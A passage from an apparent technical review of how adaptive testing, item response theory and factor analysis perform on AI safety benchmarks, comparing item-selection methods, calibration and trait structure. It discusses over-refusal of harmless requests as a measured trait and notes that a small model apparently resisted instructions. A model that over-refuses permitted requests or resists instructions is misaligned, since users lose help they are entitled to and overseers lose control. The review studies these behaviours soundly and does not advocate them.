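They compared the adaptive test with random items and with several fixed sets. One way to build a fixed set is to repeatedly add the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. The table shows how well each approach reproduced the full ranking at the length where the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the figures for that benchmark are from the longest test they tried. The spread column shows the standard deviation of the items'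 discriminations divided by their mean.

| Benchmark | Models | Items in bank | Spread | Items asked | Adaptive | Fixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
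| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

On AIR-Bench, a set of prompts covering 314 categories of risk, six adaptive items ranked ten unfamiliar models about as well as the whole benchmark did, while six random items did much worse. With 38 items, though, the two methods did almost equally well, with adaptive selection reaching 0.94 and random selection 0.93. A random test of 38 items saves 99.3% of the cost of the full benchmark, so adaptive selection can only save part of the remaining 0.7%. That is hardly worth the trouble when prompts cost a fraction of a cent, but it could be worthwhile if each item needed a human judge.

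The figure of six items is also less certain than it looks. In an abstract on the ICML website, Spagliardi and colleagues report a 99.7% saving on AIR-Bench, which leaves about 17 items, whereas their full text reports 99.9%. Correlation tends to rise slowly near 0.90, so a small change in the analysis can greatly change the number of items needed to reach it.

Random selection catches up quickly because the average over even a few dozen random items is close to the full score. Suppose the models' full scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between models is then 0.04, and the noise variance from one random item is about 0.2, five times as large. A random test of n items should therefore have a correlation of roughly √(n/(n + 5)) with the full score, which is 0.74 for 6 items and 0.94 for 38. The mean and standard deviation are invented, but the results are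 very close to the 0.73 and 0.93 that the study measured.

Spagliardi and colleagues instead suggest that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items, that adaptive selection soon uses them up, and that larger random samples include the same items by chance. The first two claims are plausible, but the third can't account for much of the catching up, because 38 random items from a bank of 5,694 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 100 most discriminating.

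On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, random items did as well as adaptive ones even in very short tests. With nine items, both kinds gave a correlation of 0.88. The study attributes this to low variance between models. That explanation seems backwards, since models with similar scores should be harder to rank from a few items. A correlation of 0.92 from 17 random items suggests instead that the models differ widely and that most items reflect the difference.

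On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, selecting items gave worse results than choosing them at random when the test was long. With 19 items, methods based on item response theory had a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random items. By 68 items the two were equal. Random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000.

The fixed sets usually scored slightly below the adaptive test at the lengths in the table, and sometimes above it at greater lengths. On AIR-Bench, the fixed set scored 0.95 with 38 items, slightly better than the adaptive test. On HarmBench, a fixed set with one representative from each cluster of similar items scored 0.94 with 17 items, the best result of any method. But no single way of building a fixed set was best on every benchmark, and an evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results.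 The adaptive test was the safer choice for very short tests on most of these benchmarks.

### Predicting where selection will help

Spagliardi and colleagues propose the spread of item discriminations as a quick diagnostic for how much adaptive selection is likely to help. If all items have similar discriminations, the spread is near 0 and picking the most discriminating ones brings little benefit. If most items discriminate poorly and a few discriminate very well, the spread is high and selection should help a great deal.

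The diagnostic is right about some benchmarks, such as AIR-Bench, which has a high spread and gained a lot from adaptive selection. But SimpleSafetyTests gained almost as much despite having the lowest spread of the six, with 20 adaptive items scoring 0.91 against 0.75 for random ones. HarmBench has a moderate spread and showed no gain. SafetyBench has the second-highest spread, but random selection overtook the adaptive test.

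One reason for the failures is that the spread doesn't measure difficulty. On SimpleSafetyTests, most models pass most items, so a random sample contains many items that provide almost no information about a given model. Choosing items at the right difficulty can help there even if all the discriminations are similar. The spread also doesn't show whether random items are already good enough, as they were on HarmBench.

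The spread may also be partly an artefact of small cohorts. WMDP and SafetyBench have the two highest values, and each had only 29 models. Having fewer models makes estimates of discrimination noisier, which can make the discriminations look more varied than they are. An evaluator would learn more from replaying the short test on existing answers and comparing it with a random subset than from the spread. This requires only the recorded answers already used to calculate the spread, and the entire analysis of the six benchmarks took one to two hours on ordinary processors.

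### Ten items or fifty

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models and a stricter comparison. They recorded answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They split the models at random 20 times, each time calibrating on 75% of them and testing on the rest. Their main measure was the error in the predicted full-benchmark score. They predicted that score using a curve, fitted on the calibration models, that converts short-test results into full scores. They also drew 100 random item sets at each test length and converted their results the same way, so any advantage for the adaptive test has to come from the choice of items.

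With about ten items, the adaptive test had 18% to 34% less error than randomly chosen items on three benchmarks: HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which consist of harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

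The study's figure of a 97% to 99% saving compares ten adaptive items with the full benchmark. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items, which have 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random items. Adaptive selection therefore saves between 5 and 13 prompts per benchmark. The rest of the saving, a few hundred prompts, comes from accepting a less precise answer, and a short random test would save those prompts too.

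The adaptive test kept its advantage for longer on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of a random test, which needed about 55 items to match it. It ranked the models with a correlation of 0.92, which random selection needed about 75 to 100 items to reach. The two methods' results converged beyond 100 items. A fixed test did better than random selection at lengths of 10 to 50 items but did worse on longer tests.

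How Fonseca Rivera and colleagues defined the combined score mattered more than how they chose the items. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so these two scores partly cancel in a plain average of all eight. When the researchers reversed the over-refusal score before averaging, the rank correlation from 25 random items rose from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their selection methods improved on random items by that much.

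They also built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three traits they found in the suite. For refusal strictness, the typical error was 4.7 points with the fixed test and 6.2 with random items. For truthfulness, it was 4.1 and 4.8. For contextual harm, the two errors were nearly the same, at 6.5 and 6.7.

These errors are small enough to separate a cautious model from a permissive one, but too large for the weekly evaluator to notice a fall in safe answers from 90% to 86%. Giving successive versions the same fixed items would help, because items that happen to be too easy would raise both versions' scores. An adaptive test may give them different items and lose some of that benefit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 40-item tests could tell apart 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. Most of those pairs combined models from different developers, though, and 24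 of the 41 pairs that the tests couldn't separate were snapshots or size variants from the same developer.

### Why the studies disagree on HarmBench

On HarmBench, one study found that adaptive selection was no better than random, while the other found a clear advantage. The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues ranked, 19 scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the full benchmark, so their totals differed by at most about 20 answers. Putting these models in the wrong order lowers the rank correlation considerably but adds almost nothing to the average score error. An adaptive test that improved the estimates for models in the middle of the range could reduce the score error a lot while barely changing the rank correlation.

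The two studies' adaptive results are close. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 for ten adaptive items on their three best benchmarks, compared with 0.88 for nine items on HarmBench in the other study. They give no rank correlation for ten random items on HarmBench. That figure might be just as high, in which case the studies would agree about ranks.

The studies also used different versions of the test. Spagliardi and colleagues used 400 items and counted an answer as safe only if HELM's judge put it in the highest safety category. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the benchmark's own judge and 296 items, after removing those that no model answered or that every model answered alike. If a model declined to explain how to pick a lock but described the lock's parts in detail, a strict cut-off could count the answer as unsafe and a lenient one as safe, so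 the same item could differ in difficulty between the studies.

The judge can also affect how well the formula fits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a parameter for lucky passes improved one of their standard measures of fit on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench. They suggest that a lenient judge may give even very unsafe models some chance of passing certain items. The two-parameter formula doesn't account for this minimum chance, so it would overestimate the information from those items. Both studies used this formula, but their judges may not have been equally lenient.

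Finally, the two studies calibrated on different models, 67 in one and up to 144 in the other. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. The easiest check would be to calculate both measures for adaptive and random tests on the same table of answers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their table.

### Calibration with too few models

Adaptive selection depends on accurate estimates of item properties, and estimates from a small cohort can be badly wrong. If an item is calibrated on six models, and the three safest pass while the three least safe fail, a steeper curve between the two groups always fits the answers better, and a vertical step fits them perfectly. The estimated discrimination therefore grows without limit unless the fitting procedure constrains it. Such perfect splits are rare with thousands of human examinees, but with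 a hundred models and thousands of items, some will occur by chance, and adaptive selection favours those items.

In the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the 25 most discriminating items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

They then added a prior that treats very high discriminations as unlikely, so the fitting program assigns one only when the evidence is strong. The retained discrimination rose to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while the estimates for most other items hardly changed. The prior reduces overfitting to the answers but doesn't make them more informative.

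Even when an item's true discrimination is 68% of the estimate, the error is sizeable. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the item provides about 46% of its estimated information when the model has an even chance of passing. If every item in a test were like this, the true standard error would be about one and a half times the reported one. A test that stopped at a reported standard error of 0.3 would have a true standard error of about 0.44. Random selection doesn't favour overestimated items, so this problem affects it less.

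Poor calibration may explain part of the result on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten of 29 models, which left 19 to calibrate 11,435 items. They also used priors, but 19 answers per item is very little data. Random items scored with the same item properties reached 0.97 while the adaptive test reached 0.82, so the properties were good enough for scoring but not for choosing items. A fixed set drawn equally from four difficulty levels reached 0.91.

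However, WMDP had the same small cohort, and adaptive selection still helped there. Another possibility is that the SafetyBench items with the highest estimated discrimination came mostly from a few of its seven safety categories. A breakdown by category would show whether this happened, but the study doesn't report one. Until one is available, an evaluator with only a few dozen models for calibration should probably spread the items across topics and difficulties, or choose them at random.

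### What recorded answers leave out

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer from each model to each item at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. If a recorded answer is unusual for the model, the short test and the full benchmark both count the same answer, so comparing them doesn't show that it is unusual. Replay therefore understates the error of a live short test whenever answers vary, and some of these models did give different answers when the researchers asked again.

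Agreement also rises trivially when the short test makes up much of the bank, because both scores are then based largely on the same answers. With 63 of the 100 items in SimpleSafetyTests, even random selection had a correlation of 0.96. The results for six items out of 5,694 don't have this problem.

Both safety studies use the benchmark itself, with its faults, as the standard of comparison. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* partly avoided this problem by predicting ranks on a second benchmark of the same capability. Spagliardi and colleagues decided against a similar check because safety benchmarks cover such different kinds of harm that doing well on one needn't mean doing well on another. That is a reasonable objection to pairing arbitrary benchmarks, but without such a check the study has no outside evidence of validity. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests,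 so they would be a sensible pair to try first.

Random splits also make the held-out models look less familiar than they are. The 192 models in the larger safety study include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family and 11 from DeepSeek, several of them successive releases. A random split will usually put some models from a family in the calibration cohort and others in the test group. A new model from a new developer could be much harder to measure.

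On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues held out all 321 models of the Mixtral family and calibrated on the rest. With a standard error limit of 0.1, the error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. When they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones, the error in accuracy was again 4.4 points, and the error in θ rose from 0.084 to 0.126. The method still worked, but less well than on random splits. Neither safety study held out whole families or later releases.

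Safety items could go out of date faster than science questions, because developers train models to refuse particular kinds of request. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* describes a related problem for capability tests. If no model in the calibration cohort could answer certain questions, the cohort's answers don't show which of those questions is hardest, so the test can't measure small differences between new models that are better than any in the cohort.

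This matters in practice for the existing safety calibrations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included recent models from several developers, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3. But their OpenAI models include no full-size GPT-5 or later, only smaller versions such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. Their newest Claude models are Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4, the only Opus model they tried, lacked answers on at least one benchmark, so they left it out of the analyses that combine all eight. Spagliardi and colleagues don't name their models. Anyone using either calibration on a current flagship model should first run the full benchmark on a few models of that generation and check that the chosen items still separate them.

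## Correlations between models: how many traits a safety profile needs

An evaluator has to decide how many traits an adaptive test will measure before running it. Factor analysis can help by looking for a few unobserved traits that could explain why models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated.

If models that score high on one benchmark of harmful requests also score high on another, a single trait, such as a general readiness to refuse, may explain the agreement. A benchmark's loading on the trait is the correlation between its scores and the trait. If one trait explains all the agreement, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

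Suppose two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.8, two truthfulness benchmarks also correlate at 0.8, and neither refusal benchmark correlates with either truthfulness benchmark. Explaining this pattern takes two traits, one for refusal and one for truthfulness. With a single trait, the loadings would have to be about 0.9 to give a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, and then the refusal benchmarks would correlate strongly with the truthfulness benchmarks too.

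### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to each of their eight benchmarks separately, which gave every language model eight trait estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69%, and three 77%. They kept three factors and named them after the benchmarks that loaded on each.

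| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

The explained variance rises with every extra factor, so it can't show when to stop adding them. The researchers used three other criteria. One, the root mean square error of approximation, measures how far the correlations implied by the factors are from the observed ones. Values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The one-factor solution scored 0.32, and extra factors lowered the error, but no solution reached 0.06. Another, the comparative fit index, measures how much better the factors fit the data than a baseline in which all the benchmarks are unrelated. Two factors scored 0.88,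 below the usual minimum of 0.95, and three scored 0.97.

Parallel analysis checks whether factors as large as those observed would appear by chance. The researchers generated 1,000 random datasets of the same size and kept a factor only if it was larger than the factor of the same rank in 95% of them. Three factors passed this test, but only two passed a version based on principal components, which summarise all the variance in the scores and not only the part that benchmarks share. That version tends to keep too few factors.

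Results from an analysis of the individual items were similarly mixed. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for held-out models, a third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth added little. Two traits scored best under a criterion that penalises extra parameters more heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use the third factor to describe additional structure.

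### Why an average misleads

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two sets of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. An average of the three therefore counts one behaviour twice and partly cancels it with its side effect. Here are two invented models:

| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
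|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 |
| Model D | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

Model C refuses nearly every harmful request but also three-quarters of the harmless ones. Model D answers most harmless requests but complies with 40% of the harmful ones. Suppose D's developer makes it refuse more requests of both kinds, so that it gains 15 points on each harmful benchmark and loses 24 on the harmless one. Its average rises to 72, even though it now refuses a third of harmless requests instead of a tenth.

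Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging helps here, as it did with all eight benchmarks, raising the rank correlation between the estimate from 25 adaptively chosen items and the full three-benchmark average from 0.79 to 0.96. But the new average measures how much a model refuses, not how safe or useful it is. Model C would score 87, Model D would score 43, and a model that refused everything would score 100.

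An evaluator should report separate rates for harmless and harmful requests, even if a single trait with two ends describes most models fairly well. Over-refusal has a strong negative correlation with the harmful benchmarks, between −0.67 and −0.77, but either benchmark still leaves 41% to 55% of the variance in over-refusal unexplained. If a developer taught a model to answer harmless requests without weakening its refusal of harmful ones, the improvement would show up in that unexplained part.

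*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports this separation with a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. It also found a strong negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores. For each pair of benchmarks, it tested whether two separate traits predicted held-out answers better than one shared trait. Separate traits helped most when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal. However, the paper used a Rasch model, which can't represent a trait that improves one score and worsens the other, so some of the benefit may come from the negative correlation rather than a second trait.

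### Three tests of 25 items

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors, using less than 2% of the suite in total. When the tests ranked held-out models, the correlations were 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.89 for contextual harm and 0.83 for truthfulness. Random sets of 25 items gave 0.90, 0.87 and 0.67, so choosing the items improved the rankings much only for truthfulness.

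Keeping the traits separate also helped. The truthfulness test ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73. A pooled test that spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks reached only 0.60, presumably because fewer of its items were about truthfulness.

### What the factors might be measuring

The three factors correspond closely to how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use language models to score answers, and the only two that use string matching make up the contextual harm factor. String matching can count a model that declines in unusual words as having complied, so the contextual harm factor may partly measure how often models use stock refusal phrases.

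Desai and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested whether benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlate more strongly when they share a subject or a scoring format. Format was about twice as strong a predictor as subject. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like tests that scored free answers to harmful requests. When they reduced format to two categories, scored by a language model or not, it remained a strong predictor and subject stopped mattering.

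The judges can't be the whole explanation for the refusal factor. A general readiness to refuse would make OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction from the others, but a shared judge wouldn't obviously do that. For the other two factors, the simplest check would be to score all the recorded answers with one judge and repeat the analysis, which would need no new model runs.

The names also fit the benchmarks imperfectly. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it helps define "truthfulness". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves list AdvBench under refusal, not contextual harm. AHB loads on refusal strictness, but its scores correlate at −0.56 with TruthfulQA's, even though the refusal and truthfulness factors are almost unrelated. If AHB depended only on the refusal factor and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their scores would be almost uncorrelated, so at least one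 of them must depend on something else too.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the names summaries of the loading patterns, not validated traits. Validating "truthfulness" would mean showing that it predicts both scores on other truthfulness tests, with different formats and judges, and whether models tell the truth outside tests. Even predicting scores on other tests could be difficult, because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label often correlate weakly, with some pairs of refusal benchmarks near zero or below. They point out that the benchmarks may still be well made, since a concept such as refusal may cover several behaviours.

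### How the sample affects the answer

A factor can only appear if the suite contains benchmarks that measure it. Five of the eight benchmarks consist of harmful requests, one tests over-refusal, and none tests risk-taking or flattery. The truthfulness factor rests on two benchmarks that correlate at 0.52, and the contextual harm factor rests on two that correlate at 0.58. Adding or removing one benchmark could change either factor considerably.

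Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded that safety is mainly one trait. They used 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. The largest factor explained 7.37 times as much variance as the next, well above their threshold of 3. On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. The two studies are compatible despite their apparently opposite conclusions, because a prompt bank without harmless requests can't reveal a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Their result suggests that models which refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, but it is little evidence about the rest of a behaviour profile.

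The 61 "configurations" in the study were also closely related, because they were 16 models run at different sampling settings. Settings that made answers more random also tended to make them less safe. If that happened across all kinds of harm, it would have made the general factor look larger.

Unstable answers can have the opposite effect. In a simulation with a single true trait, Zhang and colleagues found that the largest component explained 24% of the variance when each model answered each prompt once, and 73% with ten answers per prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per item, but they first combined at least 200 items into each trait estimate, which averages out much of the noise.

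Relatedness is a problem for their study too, since seven developers supplied 122 of the 192 models in the full roster. With 134 independent models, a correlation of 0.58 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.46 to 0.68. If the models were only as informative as 20 independent ones, the range would be about 0.19 to 0.81. Parallel analysis uses random datasets with independent rows, so it may make the third factor look more secure than it is. Desai and colleagues accounted for relatedness in their own correlations by resampling whole families of models when calculating the uncertainty.

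A trade-off that appears in a small sample of models can disappear in a larger one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Two of the benchmarks appeared to rank a small group of models in opposite orders, but the pattern disappeared in a panel of 18 models. One component still explained 41% to 49% of the variance in the panel's scores, depending on the type of correlation. In the rank-based analysis, however, parallel analysis kept no factors, so the study did not infer a general safety trait.

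### Profiles of behavioural style

An evaluator can also choose the traits in advance and check whether the resulting profile is stable. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (August 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues did this with 20 behavioural patterns drawn from human questionnaires in five domains: conscientiousness, risk-taking, giving way to others, honesty and humility, and impulsiveness. They made a model choose between two ways of acting in a given situation instead of asking it to describe itself.

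Both options had to be sensible, so that a model couldn't just pick the answer that sounded better. In one scenario, six bags of mixed-up groceries are on the kitchen counter and floor. The model can sort the groceries now or leave them in the bags and find things as it cooks. A model's profile is the proportion of its choices that go in a given direction on each pattern.

The researchers wrote 3,200 scenarios, 40 for each pattern in each of four settings. The four settings have the model say what it would do itself, advise a user on everyday life, advise a user on a task, and carry out a task. To check stability, the researchers split each pattern's scenarios in half within each setting and correlated the two resulting profiles. The correlation averaged 0.93, or 0.96 after a standard correction for the halves being shorter than the full test.

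A profile can pass this check without distinguishing one model from another. If nearly every model avoids ethical risks and keeps things organised, the two halves of a profile will agree because all the profiles have a similar shape. A better check would also correlate halves from different models' profiles and see how much lower those correlations are.

Agreement was weaker between settings, where a model's profiles correlated at 0.76 on average (range 0.37 to 0.97). The two advice settings agreed best, at 0.89. The typical pattern varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings, so a short test using only first-person choices could give a precise but misleading estimate of how a model carries out tasks.

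The "behavioural mode axes" in the study are directions in a model's internal activations, not statistical factors. To find one, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of rationales for the two ways of acting, ran them through the model and averaged the differences in its activations. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model answered new scenarios. Across seven models, this raised the rate of one choice from 21% to 83%, and a negative multiple lowered it to 10%.

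This is good evidence that the choices depend on something researchers can manipulate inside the model, but changing 20 choice rates doesn't show that there are 20 separate traits. The profiles came from only nine models, all from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and differences among nine models can reveal at most eight dimensions, however many patterns the researchers measure.

### Few studies of latent classes

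Models might also fall into distinct types, but no published study seems to have fitted a latent class model to their answers on safety benchmarks. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) grouped models by the similarity of their questionnaire answers, but this kind of clustering doesn't estimate how likely each type is to give each answer.

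The closest example concerns social attitudes. Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, asked models to agree or disagree with 640 statements about hierarchy, equality, individualism and fate. They reduced each model's answers to four scores, then sorted nine models into six "personas" using latent profile analysis, a version of latent class analysis for continuous scores. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, were classed as "Structured Institutionalists".

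Nine models are far too few for six classes. Three of the classes contain one model each, and the other three contain two each. The analysis had only 36 numbers, and six classes require estimating 24 averages and five class proportions, even before any variances. A class with one member can also fit that member ever more closely as its variance shrinks, which makes extra classes look better than they are. Six was the largest number of classes the researchers tried. The models also differed little, with average agreement with the statements about hierarchy ranging only from 3.44 to 3.69 on a five-point scale.

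Even with enough models, classes can be hard to interpret. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) notes that latent classes may differ only in how their members are distributed on a shared trait, with the items working the same way in every class. A "strict" class and a "permissive" class could then be two ranges on one scale of refusal. To justify separate types, a researcher would need to show that classes predict the answers of new model families better than continuous traits do. Researchers could reasonably test this on the released answers from the eight safety benchmarks.

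## Experiments on models given a known tendency

A researcher who tells a model to avoid risk knows roughly how the model should score on a test of risk aversion, and can check whether the estimated trait moves in the right direction and by the right amount. Replay studies and correlations between models only compare test scores with other test scores, so they have no known answer to check against.

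A researcher who instructs a model to show a tendency knows the instruction, but not how strong a tendency it produced. If a model told to be mildly cautious is estimated to have average caution, the test may have missed the caution, or the model may not have followed the instruction. A close match between the instruction and the estimate is more informative, because it requires both that the model followed the instruction and that the test detected the result.

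### A curve with two sides

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used this design to test a formula for propensities that a model can have too much of. The 2PL can't represent these. One of the study's items offers a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. Yellow is the right answer. A model that strongly prefers red or blue picks the car of that colour, so a model is likely to answer correctly only if its preference falls in a band between the two. On the study's scale, which runs from −3 (extreme preference for blue) to +3 (extreme preference for red), this item's band is −2 to +2.

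Psychometricians call a model a dominance model if its curve keeps rising and an ideal point model if its curve is hill-shaped. In *Assessing Model Fit of the GGUM*, Alzarouni and De Ayala explain the difference using attitude surveys. Under a dominance model, people agree with a statement if their own opinion goes further than the statement, whereas under an ideal point model they agree if their opinion is close to it.

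The formula multiplies two logistic curves, one rising at the lower edge of the band and one falling at the upper edge. For a band from l to u, the probability of success is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²,

where r is half the width of the band and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

The divisor makes success certain at the midpoint of every band. Without it, items with narrow bands would have a lower maximum probability of success, even though a narrow band only means that the item tolerates less bias. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. An unbiased model picks the blue pot whether it holds $101 or $200. A slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake when the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a much stronger preference when the blue pot holds $200.

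The adjusted discrimination, a′, makes the sides of narrow bands steeper, which keeps the chance of success at the edges close to one half. When a is 1, that chance lies between 0.50 and 0.57 for bands of any width. If the upper edge is so high that no model reaches it, the formula reduces to the 2PL with difficulty l.

For a band from −2 to 4 with a = 1, r is 3, a′ is 1.40 and the divisor is 0.97. At θ = −2, the rising curve is 0.5 and the falling curve is almost 1, so the chance of success is 0.5/0.97, or 0.52. The chance rises to 0.69 at θ = −1.5 and to exactly 1 at the midpoint, θ = 1.

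The formula assumes that a model at the midpoint of an item's band always succeeds. This is a strong assumption, since models make careless mistakes and judges misread answers. Suppose an unbiased model (θ = 0) fails an item by mistake, and the item's band runs from −3 to 3. With a = 1, the formula gives that failure a probability of 0 at θ = 0, 0.7% at θ = 0.5 and 3.3% at θ = 1. This one failure therefore rules out the true value and pushes the estimate away from it. Giving every item a small chance of failure at all values of θ would prevent this.

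### Choosing items on a hill-shaped curve

An item's information is still the squared slope of its curve divided by P(1 − P). The table shows the results for the band from −2 to 4. Because the curve is symmetrical, each row applies to two values of θ.

| θ, lower side | θ, upper side | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| −2 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| −1.5 | 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
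| 0 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The item is most informative near the edges of its band, because models in the middle nearly always succeed. An adaptive test should therefore pick items with an edge close to the current estimate, rather than items whose band is centred on it.

A single failure doesn't show which side of the band the model is on. A model at −3 and a model at 5 have the same chance of passing this item, so neither a pass nor a failure helps separate them. Under the 2PL, a failure always lowers the estimate.

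The standard selection rule can make this worse. Suppose the program's best estimate is −3 but 5 is equally plausible. One available item has the same band as before, from −2 to 4, and another has a lower edge at −2 and no upper edge. At θ = −3 the first item has 0.32 units of Fisher information and the second has 0.20, so the program chooses the first, which can't distinguish −3 from 5. The second item can, because a model at −3 would pass it 27% of the time and a model at 5 would pass it 99.9% of the time. Its expected information gain is 0.52 bits, compared with 0 for the first item. Expected information gain is therefore a safer rule for hill-shaped items, at least until the responses show which side of the hill the model is on.

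Survey researchers face the same problem with human respondents. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) found that hill-shaped models can produce several peaks of plausible values for a respondent's position. An item with an asymmetrical curve gave at least a little information about which side the respondent was on.

For multiple-choice items, a simpler remedy is to record which wrong answer the model chose. Whether it picks the red car or the blue car probably shows which colour it prefers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula uses only success or failure, so it discards this evidence.

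Adaptive tests can use hill-shaped curves. *Computerized classification testing under the generalized graded unfolding model* (Wang and Liu, 2011) introduces two ways of selecting items for attitude tests that sort people into categories. Both were accurate and efficient in simulations.

The new formula could still cause problems when a band is narrow. With a = 1, a band from 0 to 1 gets an a′ of 7.4 and about 15 units of information at its edges, 29 times as much as the item in the table. A standard error of 0.3 requires only about 10 units, so one such item could end the test. The formula calculates an item's discrimination from the width of its band, whereas an ordinary calibration estimates it from models' answers. An evaluator should therefore check the calculated value against real answers before using it to decide when to stop.

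### How closely the estimates followed the instructions

The study covered preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism. Each propensity had about 350 multiple-choice items, 1,412 in all. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept the items easy so that mistakes would reflect bias and not a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned each item its band using a written rubric for the propensity, so an evaluator could add new items to a bank without first calibrating them on dozens of models.

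The experiments covered twelve models: GPT-4o, o1 and ten open-weight models from six families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. None is a current flagship. Each model took each test eight times, once with no system prompt and once at each of seven instructed levels from −3 to +3. For example, the instruction for +2 on risk aversion was to take the safer option unless the stakes were high, such as when the risky option had more than twice the expected value.

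The study gave every model every item, so its results are evidence about the formula and the items, not about a short adaptive test. The standard errors still suggest how many fewer items an adaptive test might need. With all 350 risk items, many standard errors are around 0.2, which corresponds to 25 units of information, or about 0.07 per item. An item like the one in the table provides up to 0.52 units, so if the formula is right, about 50 well-chosen items could match the precision of all 350.

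The estimated levels mostly tracked the instructed levels. The correlation between them was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. It reached 0.9 for all twelve models on colour preference but for only four on introversion.

A high correlation can hide poor resolution, though. GPT-4o's correlation on colour preference was 0.96, yet its estimates at −1, 0 and +1 were 0.13, 0.24 and 0.17, while those at −2 and +2 were −2.32 and 2.47. The estimates distinguish a strong bias from neutrality but don't distinguish a mild bias from neutrality, either because mild instructions didn't change GPT-4o's behaviour or because the items didn't detect the change. Llama 3.2's correlation on ultracrepidarianism was 0.95, but its estimates rose only from −1.64 to −0.18 across the whole range of instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that this small model either couldn't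 follow the instructions or resisted them.

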